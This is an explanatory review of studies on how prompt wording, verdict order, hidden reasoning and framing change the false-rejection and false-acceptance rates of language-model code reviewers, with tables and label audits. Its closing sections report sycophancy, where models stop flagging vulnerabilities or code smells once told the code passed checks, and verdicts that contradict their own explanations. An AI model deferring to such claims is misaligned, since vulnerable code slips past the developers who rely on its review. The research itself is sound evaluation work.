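Chen and colleagues saw a related error when they had models check restaurant recommendations. When every piece of evidence was clearly labeled with the restaurant it described, about half of the remaining false rejections occurred because models treated a criterion as failed when no review confirmed it. A model reviewing code makes much the same mistake when it rejects a function because it can't rule out a problem.

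Jin and Chen call the overall pattern "over-correction" and say that asking for a repair leads the model to assume that something needs repair. The wording of the prompt makes this plausible, since two of its three steps apply only after a NO. But Jin and Chen tested only one wording of each of the three prompts, and they acknowledge that small changes in phrasing could shift the results and that a longer prompt may suggest stricter standards of review. The experiment therefore shows the effect of this particular explain-and-fix prompt as a whole, and can't isolate the effect of asking for a fix.

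The categories also depend on the assumption that every rejected program was correct. If a program has a real bug, "logic error" may accurately describe the bug.

### Six newer models

Farrag reused Jin and Chen's programs and prompts in November 2026 and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Six reviewers, each from a different company, judged every program with all three prompts, in random order, at the provider's default temperature. Before the main run, Farrag set five percentage points as the smallest increase in false rejections that would justify changing prompts.

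Farrag first checked the programs' labels against stronger tests and removed those that failed the check. This left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled faulty. The false-rejection rates on these audited programs were:

| Reviewer | Verdict-only | Verdict and explanation | Explain-and-fix | Increase from first to last, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 2.6 (0.0 to 5.2) |
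| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.4) |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 6.4 (4.0 to 8.7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 7.8 (4.9 to 10.6) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.1) |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 5.4 (4.0 to 6.7) |

The increases compare verdicts from the same reviewer on the same program, so a few differ slightly from the gap between the two rates. All six reviewers became stricter, although the evidence for GPT-6 Luna is marginal. The interval for the overall increase includes five points, the size Farrag had chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether the increase was at least that large. False acceptances hardly changed, at 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the explain-and-fix prompt.

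In this study, asking for an explanation accounted for 3.4 points of the increase, and also asking for a fix added another 1.9.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. With the explain-and-fix prompt, GLM rejected 5.2% of the programs labeled correct, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% even when asked only for a verdict. Some of GPT-6 Luna's rejections may have been right, though, as the next part shows.

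Across 2,537 pairs of verdicts on programs labeled correct, 158 changed from YES with the verdict-only prompt to NO with the explain-and-fix prompt, and 22 changed the other way. Random changes would mostly cancel out, so they can't explain this imbalance. The net change of 136 verdicts raised the share of NO verdicts by 5.4 percentage points.

Farrag also has some repeated answers, because two scripts that sent out the prompts sometimes overlapped. The verdict changed on 88 of 3,341 repeats (2.6%). However, of 167 rejections of programs labeled correct, 28 (about one in six) became acceptances when the reviewer judged the program again. Rerunning rejections would therefore have removed some false alarms, but most of the objections came back, some because the program was faulty despite its label.

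The effect may shrink as models improve. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labeled correct, while the smaller Haiku rejected 18.6%. The prompt raised Opus's rate by 1.9 points and Haiku's by 7.8. The increase was 2.1 points for the stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus, which could be chance, and 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Two comparisons are too few to show that this holds for stronger models in general.

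### Checking the labels

Jin and Chen took their labels from the benchmarks, treating each benchmark's own solution as correct and the altered version as faulty. They acknowledged that this assumption might sometimes be wrong. Farrag checked how often it was wrong and found several problems.

**The MBPP tests never ran.** A test file for a function like `gcd` might look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
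    assert candidate(35, 21) == 7
    assert candidate(21, 35) == 7
    assert candidate(8, 12) == 4

check(gcd)
```

The first four lines only define the tests. The last line runs them, but the MBPP files that Jin and Chen released left it out. Any function that Python could load therefore passed, including all 533 copies of correct programs and 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the tests properly, 507 of the copies labeled correct passed and none of the faulty programs did. Leaving out the line disabled a check that would have exposed some wrong labels, though it didn't change any verdict or label by itself.

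**The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 tasks.** Each correct program appeared about six times on average, paired with different faulty versions. Jin and Chen made these by taking faulty beginnings of MBPP programs from an existing collection and completing them with the rest of the correct solution. A single solution can produce many faulty beginnings. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes reversing an operator in a HumanEval solution, for example changing `>=` to `<`, and then cutting the altered program off after each of several later lines to get a different faulty beginning each time.

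This repetition makes the sample look larger than it is, because six copies of a program provide little more information than one. It also multiplies the effect of a wrong label. Eight MBPP programs labeled correct failed the stronger tests, and they accounted for 46 of the 533 pairs. Correctly rejecting all eight would have counted as 46 false rejections.

**More than half of the faulty MBPP programs did not compile.** Python could not run 277 of the 528 distinct versions, mostly because of indentation errors, which could easily arise from joining two pieces of code with different indentation. The prompts told the reviewers to ignore indentation, and in 28 cases correcting it restored a program that appeared to be correct. If a reviewer followed the instructions and answered YES in those cases, its answer would have counted as a false acceptance.

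**Some of the benchmarks' own solutions were wrong.** *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) had already reported defects in 18 of HumanEval's solutions (11%). One function for checking dates rejected December 31, 1999. Farrag used the larger test set from that work, HumanEval+, and a similar set for MBPP. In all, 17 HumanEval solutions and 8 MBPP solutions failed. Only 31 of the 91 MBPP tasks had usable stronger tests, so Farrag had to rely on the original three assertions for the other 60.

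Errors like these are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate for coding tasks was 14.1%, lower than in most fields.

### Seventy-nine more faulty programs

The 10.6% and 16.0% rates are for programs that had passed this audit. But tests can miss defects, and the test oracle (the tests or reference program used to decide whether a program behaves correctly) sometimes has the same defect as the program.

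One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The benchmark's solution had passed the audit, but for an input of 7 it returns 6, and the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

Farrag found such cases by looking for valid inputs on which the programs failed. Some came from comparing programs with the reviewers' proposed fixes. Farrag then examined all 135 programs that were labeled correct but that at least one reviewer had rejected with the explain-and-fix prompt. Farrag showed that 77 were faulty. Earlier checks had already identified 38 of these, and this examination provided the first evidence of a defect in the other 39. A reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of those 39. Of the remaining 58 programs, Farrag found no defect in 23, another 29 depended on how one reads the requirement, and six kept the classification Farrag had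 given them earlier.

Many of the new defects were in the Java translations. Java's ordinary integers have a maximum size, and a calculation that exceeds it wraps around to a wrong value, while Python's integers grow as needed. The two languages also handle remainders of negative numbers differently. A faithful translation of a correct Python program can therefore be wrong in Java.

Altogether, Farrag found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that the audit had accepted as correct, or 18.6%. A reviewer that never made a mistake would have rejected those 79, so its measured false-rejection rate would have been 18.6%, higher than the average of the six real reviewers. With these labels, GLM's low rate could mean that it rarely raised false alarms, that it missed real defects, or both.

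### What the prompt does once the labels are corrected

Farrag removed the 79 programs and restored a few that the tests had wrongly excluded. On these adjudicated labels, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% with the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% with the explain-and-fix prompt. The paired increase of 2.2 points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2) was clearly below the five points that Farrag had set as the smallest increase that would matter in practice.

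The figures depend partly on what counts as a defect. Twenty-nine of the programs fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a result is too large for a Java integer. Some teams would want a reviewer to reject such code, and others would find that pedantic. If we count these programs as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

The search for defects may also have made the false-rejection rate slightly too low. Farrag looked mainly at programs that a reviewer had rejected, so the set of correct programs probably still includes faulty ones that every reviewer accepted. These increase the denominator without adding any rejections. For this reason, Farrag treats the adjudicated rates as a secondary analysis. About 260 of the 424 programs received no rejection with any of the three prompts. If a tenth of these are faulty, removing them would raise the two rates only to about 4.0% and 6.4%,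 so this bias is unlikely to change the overall result. The 29 programs with ambiguous requirements may have the opposite effect, since Farrag still counts rejections of them as false.

Farrag doesn't report how the two prompts compared on the 79 faulty programs, but we can estimate this from the corrected labels and the published rates. The six reviewers rejected these programs in about 40% of verdicts with the verdict-only prompt and about 60% with the explain-and-fix prompt. Most of the extra rejections that had seemed to be false alarms were therefore correct.

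This benefit doesn't appear in the false-acceptance rates of 1.0% and 0.8%, because Farrag removed the 79 programs instead of adding them to the faulty set. Those rates describe the benchmarks' deliberate bugs, and the reviewers caught nearly all of them with either prompt, so the explain-and-fix prompt had almost no room to do better. The prompt seems to have helped with the accidental defects, which were harder to see. However, the estimates of 40% and 60% are both too high as general detection rates, because Farrag found most of these defects by following up rejections.

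The adjudicated rates can also be converted into discrimination and threshold. This calculation is not Farrag's:

| | False rejection | False acceptance | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only prompt | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.1 | −0.27 |
| Explain-and-fix prompt | 5.9% | 0.8% | 4.0 | −0.42 |

On the deliberate bugs, the explain-and-fix prompt made the reviewers more willing to reject and left their discrimination about the same. The $d'$ values are imprecise because a few verdicts can change them considerably when error rates are this low. If the false-acceptance rate in the second row were 0.5% instead of 0.8%, a change of about eleven verdicts out of roughly 3,700, $d'$ would be slightly higher with the explain-and-fix prompt than with the verdict-only prompt. Combining six reviewers with different thresholds also tends to make $d'$ look smaller than it is for a typical reviewer.

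Asking for an explanation and a fix adds about two false rejections per hundred correct programs. It also gives the developer an explanation to check and a proposed fix that usually works when the program is faulty. If software reads only the YES or NO, the explanation and the fix have no direct use, but asking for them may still help the model catch more of the subtle defects.

### Why the two studies differ so much

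Wrong labels inflated the false-rejection rates in both studies, but they can't explain most of the difference between the two. Farrag also scored the new reviewers on the programs as Jin and Chen had released them, with the original labels and repetitions. False rejections then averaged 14.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 20.3% with the explain-and-fix prompt, about a third of the 41.9% and 60.7% that Jin and Chen had measured with older models.

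Whether the prompt itself had a smaller effect in the replication depends on how we measure it. The explain-and-fix prompt raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 points in the replication and 18.8 in the original, but the ratios were much closer, at 1.37 and 1.45. The threshold $c$, calculated from the averaged rates, fell by about 0.15 for the newer models and 0.34 for the older ones. The prompt seems to have moved the newer models' threshold about half as far, although averages over such different models give only a rough estimate.

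The evidence that better models are the explanation is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest false-rejection rates in the original study, is a small model from 2024. GPT-4o, whose results changed most with the prompt, is from the same year. The small increase for Claude Opus 5.5 also fits this explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and much stronger model than Llama, still rejected 41.6% of the programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict.

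Hidden reasoning could account for part of the difference. It lets a model work through an example and discard a mistaken objection before answering YES or NO. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and the other five reviewers used default reasoning settings. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so under Jin and Chen's prompts it gave its verdict before any analysis. Neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

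Several other things changed at the same time. Jin and Chen set the temperature to zero, but Farrag did not. The system prompts also differed, and five of Farrag's reviewers ran through an intermediary service that added a short block of text. The exact versions of two of the original models are uncertain, because Jin and Chen's paper and code give different version names for Claude and Mistral. Rerunning the original five models, or those still available, on the corrected programs would separate the effect of the models from that of the set-up.

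The replication also does not show what about the explain-and-fix prompt makes models stricter. Farrag used Jin and Chen's wording to keep the results comparable, so all of this evidence comes from one version of each prompt. Comparing each of several differently worded requests for a fix with several verdict-only prompts would show whether models become stricter because of the request itself or because of something else in this wording.

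## Reasoning before or after the verdict

All three of Jin and Chen's prompts require the answer to begin with YES or NO. Under this requirement, a model without hidden reasoning has to give its verdict before it writes any analysis, and it can't go back to change it.

A trace can correct the mistaken worry that the working `gcd` function fails when the first number is smaller. In the trace, `gcd(21, 35)` calls `gcd(35, 21)`, and three calls later the function returns 7. If a model writes this trace first, the 7 is part of its input when it gives the verdict, which makes YES more probable. If it writes NO first, the NO is part of its input when it writes the explanation. Models learn from text written by people, who usually give a reason after saying no, so the most likely continuation is an objection, even to correct code.

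Several different things get called "reasoning" in a review:

- An instruction to reason, such as "trace the code step by step", belongs to the prompt. It doesn't determine whether the trace comes before or after the verdict.
- Reasoning before the verdict belongs to the answer and can influence the verdict.
- An explanation after the verdict comes too late to influence it.
- Hidden reasoning comes before the whole visible answer, so a reply that begins with YES may follow pages of analysis. Researchers call models trained to produce it thinking models.

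### Twelve reviewers of hardware designs

Mahmud tested the effect of order on modules of 6 to 134 lines in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of 114 pairs has one specification, a correct module and a faulty one. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in the other 17, engineers planted it. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the faulty one failed. Mahmud also removed six pairs whose "faulty" modules had sound logic and failed only through quirks of the simulation, which had produced half of the apparent missed bugs.

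The models reviewed one module at a time, at temperature zero. The default prompt specified a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason, in that order. A second prompt put the reason first and instructed the model to trace signals, operators and timing before deciding.

| Reviewer | False rejection, verdict first | False rejection, reason first | False acceptance, verdict first | False acceptance, reason first |
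|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 17.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
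| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

With the default prompt, the twelve reviewers made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances, or 5.5 false rejections for every missed bug. That average describes few of the reviewers well, because five models made 252 of the false rejections and Llama alone missed 30 of the 59 bugs. At least twelve of the false rejections were not errors, because every reviewer rejected one module that was labeled correct but whose specification conflicts with the reference design.

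Many of the mistaken objections resemble the ones Jin and Chen found in Python. Some relied on timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification. Others misapplied a Verilog rule. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash objected that shifting a four-bit number would cut off its upper bits, but Verilog widens the number to fit its eight-bit destination.

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of these mistakes. Models that answered in under 100 tokens reported near certainty but were wrong on a sixth to a third of modules. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules.

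### What changes when the reason comes first

The reason-first prompt raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma. That prompt changed both the order and the instructions, so Mahmud ran two more prompts on these models to separate the effects. The error rates below are averages calculated from the published results.

| Prompt | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini | Accuracy, Gemma | Average false rejection | Average false acceptance |
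|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, no tracing instruction | 69.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict first, with tracing instruction | 67.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Reason first, no tracing instruction | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Reason first, with tracing instruction | 86.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Telling the models to trace the logic after the verdict roughly tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Telling them to give a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about eight points, and telling them to trace the logic before the verdict raised it by thirteen. The tracing instruction therefore helped only when the models followed it before giving a verdict.

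False acceptances also rose, from 2.6% to 8.8%, so some of the improvement came from a change of threshold. With the log-linear correction, GPT-4.1 mini's discrimination $d'$ rose only from about 1.8 to 2.0, while its threshold $c$ moved from −0.98 to −0.09, which means it mostly became less likely to reject. Gemma's $d'$ rose from 2.0 to 2.8 with no increase in missed bugs, so it became better at telling the modules apart. GPT-4.1 was in between. For Llama, the reason-first prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and accuracy barely changed.

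A team that worries mainly about missed bugs might therefore prefer GPT-4.1 mini with the verdict first, despite its many false alarms.

Mahmud ran the extra prompts only on the three models that had gained most, so the average results for those prompts overstate the benefit for a typical reviewer. For the other nine models, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.3 to +4.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

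Most research on other tasks finds that a model needs room to reason before it answers. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort items into invented categories and return the result in a fixed form. Adding a required reasoning field before the category raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room for improvement. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text but only 10% when forced to reply through a function call, where it wrote no reasoning. Automated reviews often use this kind of fixed reply because software can read it easily. Letting the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the accuracy that weaker models lost to a detailed format.

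Reasoning before the verdict does not always help. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model that scored short texts agreed more closely with human raters when it gave the score before the explanation. Scoring a short text may need less reasoning than checking a circuit.

Asking the same model several times was no substitute for changing the order. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models at a temperature of 0.7, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. The five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of 228 modules, and a majority vote cannot correct those errors. Mahmud also used part of the modules to choose a trio of different models and tested their vote on the rest. The vote reached 97.4% accuracy, which only matched the best single reviewer.

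### Models that think before they answer

Hidden reasoning probably explains why the order had so little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study, *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a large advantage for thinking models. It gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and predicting the correct output for a test.

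Guessing would score 50%. On average across the three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.9%, while two models without thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 59.1% and 54.8%. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, scored 65.6% and beat a model almost nine times its size that was trained specifically as a judge.

Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, so the models without thinking also reasoned before choosing. The position of the reasoning therefore can't fully explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the thinking models checking their own steps, but those models were also generally newer.

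Choosing between two answers is also easier than judging one on its own. When one of the two is known to be right, the judge can't reject both, so a tendency to reject too much does no harm. When ten of the thinking models scored each program separately from one to five, about half the pairs tied.

Switching thinking on and off within one model gives a cleaner comparison, and the results vary. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 97.4% of Mahmud's modules correctly with thinking on or off. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, thinking helped smaller models more than larger ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a gain from 75.6 to 84.5 on a multilingual test.

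A model that reasons before it answers may not base its answer on that reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new decision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, and that cutting the rest hardly affects performance. Both findings suggest that some of the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, but Mahmud's experiment suggests that reasoning can matter, because its position changed many verdicts for three models.

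### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

In Mahmud's study, when the verdict came first, the explanation ended up contradicting it in fifteen answers. One specification called for an XNOR circuit, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The module inverted both inputs and applied XOR, which outputs 1 when they differ. Inverting both inputs doesn't change XOR's output, so the circuit was still XOR. Gemma answered "correct", worked through the possible inputs and then concluded that the module was buggy. GPT-4.1 mini made the opposite mistake, calling a correct module buggy and then retracting this in its explanation. When the models gave their reasons first, they judged all fifteen cases correctly.

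Software that reads only the first verdict misses such corrections. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, had small open models compare pairs of answers and checked four of the models for this problem. Those four stated one choice and then reasoned to the other in between 0% and 5.5% of replies.

Some software goes further and forces the first token to be a verdict even when the model would have started with something else. For 924 pairs of answers where this happened, swapping the order of the answers reversed the forced choice 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the model could write first. The forced choice nearly always went to whichever answer came first. These were comparisons, so they don't show which way a forced YES or NO would lean, but they do show that a forced verdict can have very little to do with the content.

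Two of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for an explanation with the verdict. GPT-4o checked whether each verdict agreed with its explanation, without judging the code itself. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and 93% of them were rejections with a favorable explanation. It found 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews, and 88% of those were approvals that named faults. Most of the contradictions from Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small were also approvals that named faults.

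When GPT-4o's explanation contradicts its rejection, a developer who reads the explanation may see that the rejection was baseless. When Gemini describes a possible defect but answers YES, a pipeline that reads only the verdict would let the change through. Some of these approvals may be less contradictory than they look, since a reviewer can reasonably say that code meets its requirement and still mention a weakness. Jin and Chen don't report how often the explanation was right and the verdict wrong.

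Contradictions were also fairly rare. Each of the two prompts covered 1,474 programs, so GPT-4o's 61 contradictions make up about 2% of its answers, and Gemini's 147 about 5%. Contradictions can therefore account for only a small part of the false rejections.

Agreement between a verdict and its explanation is weak evidence that either is right. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how well a judge's verdict could be inferred from its explanation alone. The score was 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 82.7% for people's explanations of their own verdicts. When the model judges disagreed with the human verdict, their explanations supported the models' verdicts 65.8% of the time.

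### Whether the explanation finds the real defect

Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the real defect. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation. They were given the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the model that had written the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations that the models had marked as false technical claims and confirmed 48.

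Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku without thinking identified the real defect in every correct rejection. Most of the false claims came from models that reject often: twelve from Llama, nine from GPT-4.1 and eight from GPT-4.1 mini. In one module, the reset took effect immediately, although the specification required everything to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module but cited a legal piece of syntax and did not mention the reset. A developer who followed their advice would have changed the syntax and left the bug in place.

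Farrag found that 99.5% of explanations identified the planted defect. Jin and Chen's results for Python seem much worse. When models correctly rejected code under the explain-and-fix prompt, their explanations matched the benchmark's category of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but they matched the recorded symptom in 91% to 100%.

The two studies measured different things. In Jin and Chen's study, each bug had a label, such as "missing logic", "value misuse" or "operator misuse", and GPT-4o decided whether the reviewer's explanation fitted the label. This test was strict enough to reject a useful explanation. In one of their examples, a function that counts the digits of a number should keep dividing until it reaches 0, but the faulty version stops at 12. The reviewer quoted that condition, said that the loop should continue to 0 and gave inputs that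 would fail, which was enough for a programmer to fix the bug in seconds. The explanation still counted as a mismatch because it also described the digit-counting logic as missing, while the benchmark's label was "value misuse".

Symptoms are much easier to match, because "incorrect output" describes most bugs.

Farrag asked whether the explanation pointed to the change that made the program faulty. Farrag gave a model judge the correct and faulty versions, the lines that differed and the explanation with any corrected code removed. On this measure, a reviewer who says that the second argument of the faulty `gcd` never shrinks has found the defect, whatever category it belongs to. Of 3,643 explanations, only four pointed to a different defect. To check that the judges weren't approving everything, Farrag gave them 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to point to an unchanged line, and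 they classified all 60 correctly. However, no person checked the judgments.

Farrag's measure is closer to what a developer needs, but the 99.5% comes from short programs with planted defects, and Mahmud has evidence that planted defects are easier to catch. For each of 42 hardware designs, Mahmud tested twelve reviewers on a real mistake by a code-writing model and on an artificial one made by changing a single operator or value. In 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed the real mistake 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. One likely reason is that an artificial change stands out in otherwise sound code, while the lines around a model's own mistake were written to fit with it.

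## Being told that the code is good or bad

In the invented exchange about the working `gcd`, one sentence, "This function froze our server last night", was enough to turn a YES into a NO. Framing of this kind reaches the model with the first request, before there is any verdict for the user to challenge. It comes in several forms:

- The prompt makes a claim about the work, such as "This function passed static analysis" (a check by software that looks for known problems without running the code).
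- The request takes a fault for granted: "Find the bug in this function."
- The question asks about a good property or a bad one: "Is this function correct?" or "Is this function incorrect?"
- The code itself carries the suggestion, in a comment or in the names of its variables.

### Code that has already passed a check

A *code smell* is a sign of poor design in code that may still work, such as an overly long method. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) describes an experiment in which two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, looked for four smells in 700 samples from the MLCQ dataset and rated each smell from "none" to "critical". About 18% of the samples had the smell in question.

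A neutral prompt contained only the request for the rating. Three others each added a reassuring claim that the user was "100% confident" the code was clean, that the code followed a well-known set of design principles, or that it had passed static analysis with no warnings.

The static-analysis claim lowered *recall* the most, which is the share of real smells that a model finds ($H$ in the earlier formulas). For long methods, Llama's recall was 0.50 with the confident user and 0.04 with the static-analysis claim, while Qwen's was 0.16 and zero. After that claim, neither model found any cases of feature envy, where a method relies mostly on another class's data. Fahad and colleagues describe 0.50 as Llama's baseline, but their table gives that value for the confident user and has no recall figures for the neutral prompt, so the size of the fall from neutral wording is unknown.

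All three reassuring prompts also told the model to answer "none", so a model that did so may have been following that instruction, whether or not it accepted the reassurance. "None" was also the right answer for most samples. Under each reassuring prompt, Qwen answered "none" for all 175 feature-envy samples. This changed 72.57% of its neutral verdicts, so it must have flagged 127 samples under the neutral prompt. The samples came from a collection with only 42 cases of feature envy, so at least 85 of those flags were false rejections. The reassuring prompts therefore corrected more of Qwen's verdicts on this smell than they spoiled, but only by stopping it from detecting any feature envy.

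Fahad and colleagues also tried an evidence-first prompt. It quoted the user's comment as an unverified claim, gave the model a checklist of signs to look for in the code, and based the rating on how many the model found. Recall for long methods was 0.56 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, and for feature envy it was 0.59 and 0.39. This fits Mahmud's finding that some models do better when they reason before the verdict. But the checklist and counting rule might have raised recall even without a misleading claim in the prompt, and the researchers didn't test them with a neutral request.

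The test in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) was cleaner because its prompts left the verdict open, and it used larger and mostly newer models. Eight models reviewed 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts. One pair of prompts stated that the code "passed" or "did not pass" its pre-merge security checks. Another pair asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. The table gives the percentage-point increase in rejections from the more reassuring wording to the more alarming one.

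| Reviewer | "Did not pass": vulnerable code | "Did not pass": benign code | "Identify violations": vulnerable code | "Identify violations": benign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 9.7 | 8.5 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
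| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 15.3 |

The claim about the checks changed the verdicts of every reviewer except GPT 5.2, and it changed them about as much on benign code as on vulnerable code. Random variation can't account for most of this change. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated the experiment three times on a subset of the code, the differences in recall had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points.

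Some prompts made a more explicit claim, that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. Recall was higher with the VULNERABLE label than with the SAFE label, by 28 points for Claude and 41 for Llama 3.3. GPT 5.2's recall was 9 points lower with the VULNERABLE label.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied six models and also found that framing had a widespread effect on vulnerability detection.

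### Requests that take a fault for granted

Asking a model to "identify violations" is close to asking it to "find the bug", because both suggest that there is something to find. On average, asking for violations raised recall 16 points above that of a neutral request, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by only 3.5 points. Asking for violations could therefore help catch more bugs, but it would also increase false rejections. With Claude, it added more false rejections than correct ones.

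Average recall also fell 25 points below neutral when the prompt included a statement that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms. A warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach barely changed recall. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the warning may add little because models already associate security review with the danger of a breach.

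In signal detection terms, these changes look like shifts in the threshold for rejecting code. But the reviewers could hardly tell vulnerable code from benign code under any of the prompts. Half the code was vulnerable, so random rejections would have been right about half the time, and the reviewers did no better. The experiment therefore can't show whether framing would make a more accurate reviewer worse at telling the two apart.

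### Asking whether something is right or wrong

A reviewer that answers YES to both "Is this function correct?" and "Is this function incorrect?" has contradicted itself. By contrast, different answers to a request to verify compliance and a request to identify violations aren't necessarily contradictory, because those are different tasks.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put opposite questions of this kind to 14 models. The models judged whether answers were truthful, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether replies gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. All 14 sometimes contradicted themselves. The average rate of contradiction was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5, 7.6% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. A model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, and one that always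 said yes would contradict itself every time, so a rate above 50% suggests a strong bias towards one answer.

None of the four tasks involved code. Hwang and colleagues also don't report how often verdicts change when the same question is asked again, so some of the 5% to 8% of verdicts that flipped for the best models might have flipped without any change to the prompt.

Even a real contradiction can have several causes. A model might prefer the word "Yes", prefer whichever option the prompt lists first, or lean towards a particular verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by also changing the order and wording of the options, in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest apparent yes-or-no biases came almost entirely from the words and their positions. Several of the newest models seemed consistent when answering opposite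 questions, but only because different biases cancelled out.

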